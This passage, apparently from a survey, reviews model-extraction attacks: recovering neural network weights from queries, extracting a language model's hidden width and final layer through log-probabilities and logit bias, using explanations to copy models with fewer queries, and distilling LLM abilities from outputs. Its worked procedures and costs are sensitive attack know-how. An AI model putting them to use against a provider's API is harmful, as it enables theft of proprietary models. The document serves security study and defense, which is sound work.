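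Take a network with one neuron, $f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, which bends at (0, 0). An attacker can measure the bend in any direction $\Delta$ by taking a small step $\epsilon$ each way:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) + f(x-\epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Away from a bend, the result is zero. At (0, 0) it is 6 in the direction (1, 0) and 3 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight is twice the size of the second. In the direction (1, 1) it is 3, which is the difference between 6 and 3 rather than their sum, so the weights have opposite signs. The weights are therefore a multiple of (2, −1). The next layer can compensate for the size of the multiple, but the attacker still needs its sign, which determines the side of the bend on which the neuron is active. After finding the sign for every neuron in a layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and attack the next layer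 in the same way.

Jagielski and colleagues recovered very shallow networks from slopes, which they estimated by making small changes to the input. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to deeper networks by adapting methods that cryptographers use to find secret keys. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) credits them with recovering a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour. The attack used about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The time needed to find the signs, however, grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

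Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and applied their method to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment started from weights whose sizes were already known, and that in practice the method for finding the sizes failed beyond the third layer. They corrected the failures and recovered eight-layer networks from start to finish, though with only eight neurons per layer. The copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

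All these attacks require the attacker to see raw outputs at high precision, send any numbers as input, and know the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the last requirement. The attacker guesses a layer's width and attacks the next layer on that assumption. If the guess is too high by three, the recovered weights end in exactly three zeros. A provider therefore cannot rely on keeping a ReLU network's architecture secret.

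### Recovering a network from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes, but can follow the boundary between two labels, which is also straight until a neuron switches. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind, which took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Shamir and three co-authors, 2024) then described an attack whose number of queries and running time grow only polynomially.

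That result assumes that an attacker can observe every neuron switching on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that trained networks contain some neurons that are almost always on. The number of queries needed to see one of them switch off can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and ignoring such a neuron introduces errors into the rest of the reconstruction. They therefore infer the neuron's effect from the next layer.

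*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several layers. The networks classified digits and clothing and had 16 neurons per hidden layer. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

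The attacks took about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The four-layer network has about 13,500 parameters, so the attack needed almost 400,000 queries per parameter. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, the bill would be about $530,000 for a classifier that anyone can train on a laptop. Nearly all the queries go into finding places where the boundary bends, so a better search could greatly reduce the cost. For now, returning only labels makes it uneconomic to recover even a tiny network exactly.

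*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several other features that make language models hard to reconstruct, though they weren't designed for that purpose. The input is a sequence of tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount. The models use components other than ReLU neurons, such as attention, that the known attacks can't handle. They are also far larger than the models those attacks have reconstructed, and their APIs return numbers at limited precision.

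### Why imitation takes fewer queries

None of this prevents imitation, because an imitator doesn't need the target's weights. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied three image classifiers, each with about 5 million or 21 million parameters, using only labels and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries per copy. With ten possible labels, 45,000 answers carry at most 150,000 bits, far too few to determine 21 million weights. Much of a copy's ability had to come from elsewhere, such as the images the copier supplied and, for some copies, earlier training on a large public image collection.

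Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a copier's query budget depends less on the target model's size than on the difficulty of its task. They made effective copies using only pictures from an image generator, with fewer queries than the target had training images. A provider therefore cannot estimate how many queries a copier needs from the model's parameter count.

More informative answers still help. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of copying image classifiers, and every study that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced better copies. They also found that copies matched the target much better on inputs it classified correctly than on those it got wrong, so accurate models are easier to copy faithfully. An auditor's surrogate trained on labels is therefore likely to be least faithful on the target's mistakes, which are what most need explaining.

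### The last layer of a language model

In 2024, two groups showed that they could calculate one part of a commercial language model exactly. The last step of such a model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list, $g(x)$, by a table of weights $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns:

$$z = W\,g(x)$$

The hidden width $h$ is much smaller than $l$. For example, if a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, its 100,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

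Consider a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, in which the third logit always equals the sum of the first two. Every answer is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane, so after enough answers, each new one is a combination of two earlier ones. For a real model, the attacker sends more than $h$ different prompts, puts the logits into a table, and calculates the table's rank, the number of independent directions it contains. This rank equals the hidden width $h$. Because of rounding errors, the attacker in practice looks for the point at which the directions suddenly become negligible. On the open model LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192, Carlini and colleagues came within two of the correct width.

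The same table reveals $W$ up to a linear change. For any invertible $h \times h$ table $G$, a model with last layer $WG$ and internal numbers $G^{-1}g(x)$ produces exactly the same logits, so no set of answers is enough to distinguish the two models.

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let users add a "logit bias" $B$ to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the usual favorite, $R$. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities returned, each lifted token $i$ satisfies:

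$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query thus revealed four logits relative to $R$. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
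| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three newer models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and did publish a figure for the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They used nearly 6,000 sets of outputs to measure it at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement. From that, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time. Both guesses are uncertain, since some models have widths that are not powers of two, such as babbage-002, whose width is 1,536.

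The attack recovered only a small part of each model, its last layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no way to recover the layer before it, because their method relies on the last step being linear, and the earlier steps are nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

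### What providers withdrew, and who else was using it

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the customary 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine logit bias with log-probabilities in one request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

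The change made the attack about ten times more expensive but still possible. A user with only logit bias can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias at that point shows how far the token's logit was below the highest logit. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped every method known at the time, but it would also have taken away a tool that developers use to block unwanted words or keep output to a required format.

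By 2026, as Chlenski and colleagues found, the APIs for the Claude and GPT-5 families returned no log-probabilities at all.

Auditors could use the same data to identify models. The set of logits that a model can produce works as a fingerprint, because two different models almost never have the same set. Finlayson and colleagues showed that it could distinguish even successive training versions of one small open model, and they proposed using it to catch unannounced changes. If a provider's logits change but the fingerprint doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the provider has altered the last layer. An auditor could also use the fingerprint to find a company that sells someone else's open model in breach of the model's license, although a little retraining would disguise the model.

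These checks require the same complete outputs as the attack, so the 2024 restrictions made both more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep giving access to these outputs, because knowing a model's width doesn't let a rival rebuild that model or improve its own. That seems right about the last layer. But complete log-probabilities are also good training data for a student model, which gives providers a separate reason to withhold them.

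Removing log-probabilities entirely harms auditing more. Sentence-deletion tests like those of Chlenski and colleagues need log-probabilities but no logit bias, so the 2024 restrictions did not affect them. If an API returns only text, the auditor has to repeat each prompt and count the answers. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 repeats, and a very small probability takes many more.

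| Target | Output returned | Queries needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes (2016) | Probability | 41 on average | Exact copy |
| Logistic regression, two classes (2016) | Label | 827 on average | Over 99% agreement |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves (2016) | Label and confidence score | 1,150 | Exact copy |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons (2016) | Probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% agreement |
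| Network with 20 hidden neurons (2016) | Label | 108,200 on average | 99.2% agreement |
| ReLU network, 100,000 parameters (2020) | Raw output | About 3 million | Weights |
| ReLU network, four hidden layers of 16 (2026) | Label | About 5.3 billion | Nearly all weights |
| ReLU network, six hidden layers of 16 (2026) | Label | About 106 billion | Nearly all weights |
| Image classifier, 5 or 21 million parameters (2025) | Label | 1,000 to 45,000 | Imitation only |
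| OpenAI's ada (2024) | Top five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 2 million; under 20 million | Hidden width; last layer |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (2024) | Top five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 40 million | Hidden width |
| Entire large language model | Any | No known method | None |

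## What explanations add to a copier's queries

Some explanations let a copier reconstruct a model from a single query, while others don't reduce the number of queries it needs. A gradient or an exact counterfactual explanation gives the copier information that it would otherwise need many predictions to work out. A ranking of the most influential features seems to add little, at least for small classifiers.

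The saving is hard to measure, because many studies change the copier's method at the same time as they add the explanation.

### Gradients

A model's gradient at an input gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. For images, explanation tools often show it as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest rates.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient is its list of weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one gradient query is therefore enough to copy it. Logistic regression is almost as easy, because the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$. The two-feature model with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$ took three queries to recover from probabilities. With gradients, one query at (0, 0) would return the probability 0.622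 and the gradient (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378 gives the weights, and the probability alone gives $b$. For a classifier of images with 784 pixels, one gradient query replaces 784 predictions.

Milli and colleagues also proved a result about ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Here $A_i$ is the list of weights leading into neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight leading out of it. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the neurons that are active there. It stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and then jumps by $w_iA_i$ or its negative. For example, the one-neuron network $f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2)$ has a gradient of (0, 0) at the point (−1, 0) and (6, −3) at the point (1, 0). The difference is 3 × (2, −1), the outgoing weight times the incoming weights. With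 predictions alone, the copier had to measure the bend separately in each direction.

In a larger network, the copier has to find two points with only one switch between them, and does so by binary search:

1. Pick a random straight line through the input space and get the gradient at both ends of a long stretch of it, and in the middle.
2. If the gradients at the left end and the middle differ, at least one neuron switches in the left half, so keep that half. Otherwise keep the right half.
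3. Repeat until the stretch is so short that it almost certainly contains a single switch. The difference between the gradients at its ends is then $w_iA_i$, up to its sign.
4. Move along the line past that point and search for the next switch, until all $h$ neurons have turned up.

The copier then sends $2h$ more queries and solves $2h$ linear equations to find the signs. The whole procedure takes $O(h \log h)$ queries and, with high probability, produces a copy that is functionally equivalent to the original.

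A copier that sees only predictions needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has $dh + h$ parameters, or 78,500 with 784 inputs and 100 neurons. The number of gradient queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It is also close to the minimum of about $h$, because each gradient supplies only about $d$ numbers.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose lists $A_i$ are linearly independent, which rules out having more neurons than inputs. It also assumes exact gradients and a copier who can send any numbers as input. Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to deeper networks.

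For larger models, they compared a copy trained to match the target's gradients and predictions with a copy trained only on its predictions. The two copiers otherwise worked in the same way, so the comparison is fair. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, copying a small convolutional network (a type suited to images) to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 prediction queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

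Copying with gradients takes fewer queries partly because each answer contains more numbers. A gradient for an MNIST image has at least 784, so ten gradients supply at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions supply 10,000 probabilities. The lower number of queries still matters to a provider that charges by the query or limits how many a user can make.

A copier who doesn't know the target's design gains less from gradients. When Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11 network, gradients helped very little, but when they used a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed tenfold. A copier without suitable images may gain more. When the researchers sent random noise to the MNIST network, a copy trained on 10 gradient queries reached 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for one trained on 10,000 predictions.

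Smoothing the gradients does not help the provider. SmoothGrad, a common way of making saliency maps clearer, averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of the input. Milli and colleagues chose the settings that produced the best maps and found practically no difference in how many queries the copier needed. For a linear model, smoothing can't help because every gradient in the average is the same.

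Later work on images found similar results. In their review of explanation attacks, Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, which copies a classifier without any real images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar method that used only predictions. They also highlight an experiment by Yan and colleagues as an unusually clean comparison of one copying method with and without maps of important pixels. The maps raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

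### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows where the nearest part of the boundary is, and not only which side the input is on. In the two-feature model, the boundary is the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$. The nearest point on it to an input $x$ is:

$$c = x - \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

For the input (0, 0), this gives $c$ = −0.1 × (2, −1) = (−0.2, 0.1). The shortest route to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so a copier who sees only the input and $c$ knows both a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction. The boundary must therefore be $-0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2 = 0.05$, which is the model's equation for it with every number multiplied by −0.1. The copier can tell which side is "yes" from the label for (0, 0).

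One counterfactual is therefore enough to predict every decision the model makes, but not its probabilities, because the overall scale of the weights is still unknown.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that this works for a linear model with any number of features, $p$, provided the measure of distance is differentiable. Ordinary straight-line distance is differentiable, so the points at a fixed distance from an input form a smooth surface with no corners. The boundary touches that surface at the counterfactual, and only one flat boundary can touch a smooth surface at a given point without crossing it. The copier also needs one label to tell the two sides apart.

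If the distance has corners, their method takes $p+1$ counterfactuals. The most important such distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, because there is always a best counterfactual that changes only one feature, which people can easily follow. For the input (0, 0), this counterfactual is (−0.25, 0). It gives one point on the boundary and shows that the first feature has at least as much weight as the second, but many lines pass through that point. A second query at (0, 1) returns (0.25, 1), and the two points together fix the line. In general, $p$ independent points on the boundary are enough, and the extra query lets the copier choose inputs that guarantee independence.

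Robust counterfactuals lie a safe margin beyond the boundary, so that a small change in the applicant's circumstances doesn't reverse the decision. With these, the copier needs twice as many queries. It needs a label to go with each counterfactual and must know the size of the margin.

These results are exact, but only for an idealized service. Otto and colleagues assume that features can take any value, and that the service always finds the nearest counterfactual by a distance measure the copier knows. A real service may round its numbers, exclude changes to a person's age, or use a search that stops at a good counterfactual instead of the best one. These differences make a copy less exact or require more queries, but a copier can still collect points near the boundary.

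### Training a copy on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that counterfactuals also help to copy small neural networks. The copier sends an input, receives its label and a counterfactual with the opposite label, and adds the input and the counterfactual, with their labels, to a training set. The method doesn't depend on the target's design, and the copier can send all the queries at once.

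They tried it on networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on at least about 90% of test inputs. With 1,000 queries, agreement was about 94% for income, 93% for reoffending and 98% for default. When the income copier knew nothing about the training data and drew its inputs uniformly at random, agreement was only about 85% after 1,000 queries.

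The comparison with copying from predictions is much less convincing. The prediction-only copy of the income model agreed with the original on only 81% of inputs, despite using 8,059 queries. Its accuracy was 76%, about what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. The same is true of the prediction-only copy of the default model, whose accuracy was 78%. Those copies seem to have learned almost nothing, perhaps because one answer was much more common in their training sets. A counterfactual attack avoids this problem because it produces equal numbers of both answers, but a copier could also balance the data in other ways. Counterfactuals worked well in the study, but they probably save fewer queries than this comparison suggests.

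Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a flaw in training on these pairs. A typical surrogate places its boundary about halfway between two examples with opposite labels, but the true boundary runs right beside the counterfactual. In the two-feature model, the midpoint between (0, 0) and (−0.2, 0.1) is (−0.1, 0.05). A surrogate whose boundary passed through that midpoint would have the right slope but a constant of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

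Their solution is to send the counterfactual back to the service and ask for a counterfactual to that one. The second lies just across the boundary from the first, so the midpoint between them is almost on the boundary. Wang and colleagues found that training on such pairs gave a faithful copy with fewer queries. The method requires a service that explains both kinds of decision. It would not work on a lender that explains only refusals, because the lender would approve the first counterfactual and so would not explain that decision.

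### Exact copies of trees and forests

Each boundary in a decision tree is a threshold on one feature, so a counterfactual can reveal one of the tree's thresholds exactly. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used this to reconstruct single trees and random forests in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*.

Their copier starts with a box that contains every possible input and asks for the counterfactual nearest to its center. Suppose the box runs from 0 to 1 in two features and the center is (0.5, 0.5). If the service returns (0.5, 0.4), the model has a threshold at 0.4 in the second feature. The copier cuts the box there and repeats the process in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, the model gives the same answer throughout it, and the copier doesn't need to search it again. When no parts remain, the copier can be certain that the copy is functionally equivalent to the original.

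This certainty depends on the service finding the nearest counterfactual inside any box the copier chooses, and correctly reporting when there isn't one. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE*, a study of copying with feature scores, that deployed explanation services rarely meet this requirement. An auditor would value the same ability, since it would reveal an unusual rule that ordinary queries might never trigger.

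In experiments, the method by Khouna and colleagues needed far fewer queries than the tree attack by Tramèr and colleagues, often by orders of magnitude. Khouna and colleagues' copies of random forests also reached perfect agreement much sooner than copies trained on counterfactuals. But they tested forests only on the reoffending data, which had just five features.

The worst-case number of queries grows very quickly with the number of features. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds, the attack may need as many as $2\prod_i(s_i+1) - 1$ queries. With three thresholds per feature, the maximum is 31 queries for two features and 2,097,151 for ten. Most trees don't use every combination of thresholds, so the usual number is lower.

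Khouna and colleagues also found that the nearest counterfactuals are not always the most useful to a copier. The two attacks that train a surrogate did better with approximate counterfactuals from DiCE, a common tool, probably because these were more varied. A less exact explanation is therefore not necessarily safer for the provider.

### Feature scores

LIME and SHAP, the most common explanation methods for tabular data, score each feature's influence on one decision. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes a way to use these scores to copy a model. The copier starts with a few realistic examples, sends one, and notes which three features scored highest. It then changes those features to make new inputs, sends them, and continues until its query budget runs out. Finally, it trains a surrogate of the same type as the target.

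LIME gives this copier more useful information than SHAP does. LIME divides each numerical feature into bins before explaining a decision, and its explanation gives the bin containing the input's value. In one of the study's examples, a model recommends a crop for a field with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME's explanation gives a bin edge at about 88.5. The copier then sets the humidity to 88.49 in its next query. SHAP shows how much humidity mattered but doesn't provide a value to try next.

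In reported tests, AUTOLYCUS reproduced a decision tree for classifying irises with 10 queries, compared with 246 for an earlier attack. For a tree that predicted income, it used 1,000 queries instead of 18,323, but its copy agreed with the original on only 93.7% of inputs, while the earlier attack reconstructed the tree exactly. The two attacks also used different information and search methods, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in queries came from the explanations.

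Magara and colleagues separated these effects by changing one part of the AUTOLYCUS search at a time. They ran it on 30 combinations of six data sets and five types of model.

First, they replaced the three highest-scoring features with three chosen at random. This should have made the copies worse if rankings help a copier, but on average it made no clear difference. Using the SHAP ranking instead of random features changed agreement with the target by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and using the LIME ranking changed it by −0.64 (−2.53 to +1.18). The effect varied from case to case. On a mushroom data set, the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression.

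Changing a feature to a value just past one of LIME's bin edges, instead of changing it by a fixed step, raised agreement by 6.66 points on average. The largest gain was 41 points, for a logistic regression that recommended crops.

However, the copier could get the same benefit without LIME. By default, LIME puts its edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a set of background data. These edges depend only on the data, so anyone with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the service's edges were on average 0.71 points worse than the copier's, a difference too small to be meaningful. For the crop model, edges calculated from just one example of each crop produced a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges.

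Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, a copier that uses no explanations. It calculates its own edges, looks for varied inputs, and searches for the boundary between inputs with different labels. Withholding LIME's edges cut the AUTOLYCUS copy of the crop model from 80.4% agreement to 39.5%, but it would not protect the model from CUTPURSE, which reached 91.6% without them.

This is strong evidence against relying on hidden bin edges, within certain limits:

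- The targets were small classifiers of tabular data. Magara and colleagues make no claim about neural networks or data with very many features.
- CUTPURSE works on numerical features. On the two data sets that contained only categories, it did worse than AUTOLYCUS by 2.5 points on average.
- The copier had some realistic data, saw the target's probabilities, and trained a surrogate of the same type. When the copier had examples of only about a third of the classes, the service's edges were better than its own by 5.41 points.
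- CUTPURSE could fall behind AUTOLYCUS when it had only 100 queries.

The study also tested rankings only as a way to choose which features to change. The scores themselves can reveal much more. For a linear model with independent features, the exact SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the distance between its value and its average:

$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Suppose the two features in the running example have averages of 1 and 3, which the copier doesn't know. The SHAP scores are (−2, 3) at the input (0, 0) and (0, 2) at (1, 1). Subtracting the first pair of scores from the second gives (2, −1), the model's weights. This works only if the service calculates exact SHAP scores for the log-odds. A provider with a linear model should still treat exact scores as almost equivalent to gradients, though a ranking of the same features may be harmless.

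### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | What it reveals beyond the prediction | Query saving | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of every feature near the input | One query for a linear model; about 10 to 100 times fewer for image networks | Strong: a proof for small networks and fair experiments on image classifiers |
| Nearest counterfactual, linear model | A point on the boundary, and often its direction | One query for the whole boundary, or $p+1$, depending on the distance | Strong in theory; assumes exact answers |
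| Nearest counterfactual in any chosen box, trees and forests | A threshold, or proof that there is none | Often orders of magnitude | Strong for small models; few services offer it |
| Counterfactuals as training data | A second labeled example close to the boundary | Probably large, but uncertain | Moderate: weak comparisons with prediction-only copying |
| Exact SHAP scores, linear model | Each weight, multiplied by a distance from the average | Two queries for all the weights | Follows from the formula, under its assumptions |
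| Ranking of features | Which features mattered most | None on average | Good for small tabular classifiers, when the ranking only guides the search |
| LIME bin edges | Percentiles of the background data | Up to 41 points more agreement for the same budget, but none if the copier has similar data | Good for small tabular classifiers |

### A lender's choice

Suppose a lender uses a linear credit score and gives each refused applicant one counterfactual. To prevent copying, it allows each person only one application. The score uses income and debt, each measured in units of 10,000 above or below the average applicant's. The weights are again (2, −1), with a constant of 0.5.

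One applicant has average debt and an income 10,000 below average, which gives a score of −1.5. The nearest point on the boundary is (−0.4, −0.3). So the lender writes that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 6,000 more and owed 3,000 less.

Anyone who has that letter and the application can work out the lender's whole rule. The two changes show that income counts twice as much as debt, and the altered application shows where the boundary is. So they can tell that the lender would approve someone who earns 5,000 more than average and owes 12,000 more. Limiting each person to one application doesn't prevent this, because one explanation is enough to work out the rule.

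The same letter would also give an auditor a complete explanation of how the lender makes its decisions. For a linear model, a precise explanation of one case can contain the whole model, so the lender can't give that explanation without also giving away a copy.

A more realistic letter would leave out features that the applicant can't change, such as the length of their credit history. The changes then reveal the relative weights of only the other features. If the lender leaves out $q$ features, the copier needs $q+1$ letters from people who differ in those features.

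The lender could suggest a change to income alone, writing that the applicant needed 7,500 more. Each letter would then give a copier one point on the boundary, so the copier would need about as many letters as the score has features. For a score with 20 features, 20 refused applicants could pool their letters. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that one person could also open several accounts under different identities. A lender that has to explain every refusal can't prevent this by limiting the total number of letters.

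Rounding makes each letter less informative. If the lender rounded the 7,500 up to the next multiple of 5,000, it would ask for 10,000 more income, and the copier would know only that the boundary lay somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000. However, an applicant who followed the letter would earn 2,500 more than necessary before applying again. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes the general problem that making counterfactuals less useful to a copier means reducing their quality.

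The coarsest option is to give only the main reason, such as "income too low". A copier learns from this that income lowered the applicant's score more than debt did, but not where the boundary is. A copier who can only collect letters from ordinary applicants would need many of them, and a limit on applications would start to have some effect. A copier who can send unlimited invented applications could still copy the score from labels alone, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regressions.

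A main reason is also much less useful to the applicant, who learns what to change but not by how much. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, reports that people find examples such as counterfactuals easy to understand but have difficulty with feature scores. Replacing counterfactuals with a list of scores could therefore leave applicants worse informed, and it would not protect the model if the scores were exact.

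If the lender can tolerate publishing its rule, it should give exact counterfactuals, because applicants and auditors benefit from them. If it can't, a reasonable compromise is to give a rounded change to one feature and limit how many applications each verified person can make. That would slow down a copier, but a large group of applicants could still work out the score together.

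## Copying a language model's abilities from its answers and reasoning

Nobody knows how to work out a large language model's weights from its answers, so someone who wants the model's abilities has to train a student model on the text it produces. In 2023, students trained this way picked up a model's style more than its skill. By 2025, students trained on written-out reasoning were beating much larger models at competition mathematics.

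### Training on recorded text

The usual method is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed to shrink translation models. The copier collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and records the text that comes back. The student then learns to predict that text one token at a time. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_J$ are the tokens of the teacher's text, the loss is:

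$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log g(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $g(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's previous tokens. The loss is zero only if the student assigns probability 1 to every token in the teacher's output.

A copier who could see all the teacher's probabilities would instead use the full cross-entropy loss at each token. Suppose the teacher begins a solution with "First" 60% of the time, "Let" 30% and "We" 10%. With full probabilities, the student learns all three figures from one query. A recorded text that begins with "First" shows only that "First" is possible. If the copier sends the same prompt many times, the average loss over those samples approaches the loss on full probabilities, but measuring the three figures accurately would take hundreds of samples for the first word alone.

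Copiers can do well without the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush recorded a single translation of each sentence, which typically accounted for only 1% or 2% of the teacher's total probability. Students trained on these translations did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities when translating English to German, and about as well when translating Thai to English. Recorded text is also convenient because a copier can finish collecting it before training starts, while matching probabilities can mean running the teacher throughout the student's training (*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, 2026).

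### Style without ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested claims that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had produced each answer rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

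The students did much worse on tests with known answers. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad imitation made both students less factually accurate, but it greatly changed their style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before the training. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it used a list 83% of the time. The raters were not experts, and many seem to have accepted wrong answers that were confident and well organized.

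Narrow imitation worked better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test, the larger student made up seven of the eleven points by which it had trailed ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, the initial training on a very large amount of text, and that a stronger base model (the model a student starts from) helps far more than extra imitation data. They expected companies with a large lead in pre-training to be fairly safe from imitators.

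### Large gains from reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made imitation look much more powerful. DeepSeek had trained a model called R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. R1 writes out its working in a long reasoning trace before it answers. DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 with reasoning about mathematics, code, science or logic. It kept only the reasoning samples that reached a correct answer. The samples totalled about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues had used.

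DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on this text. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of them solved, along with three models for comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
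| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
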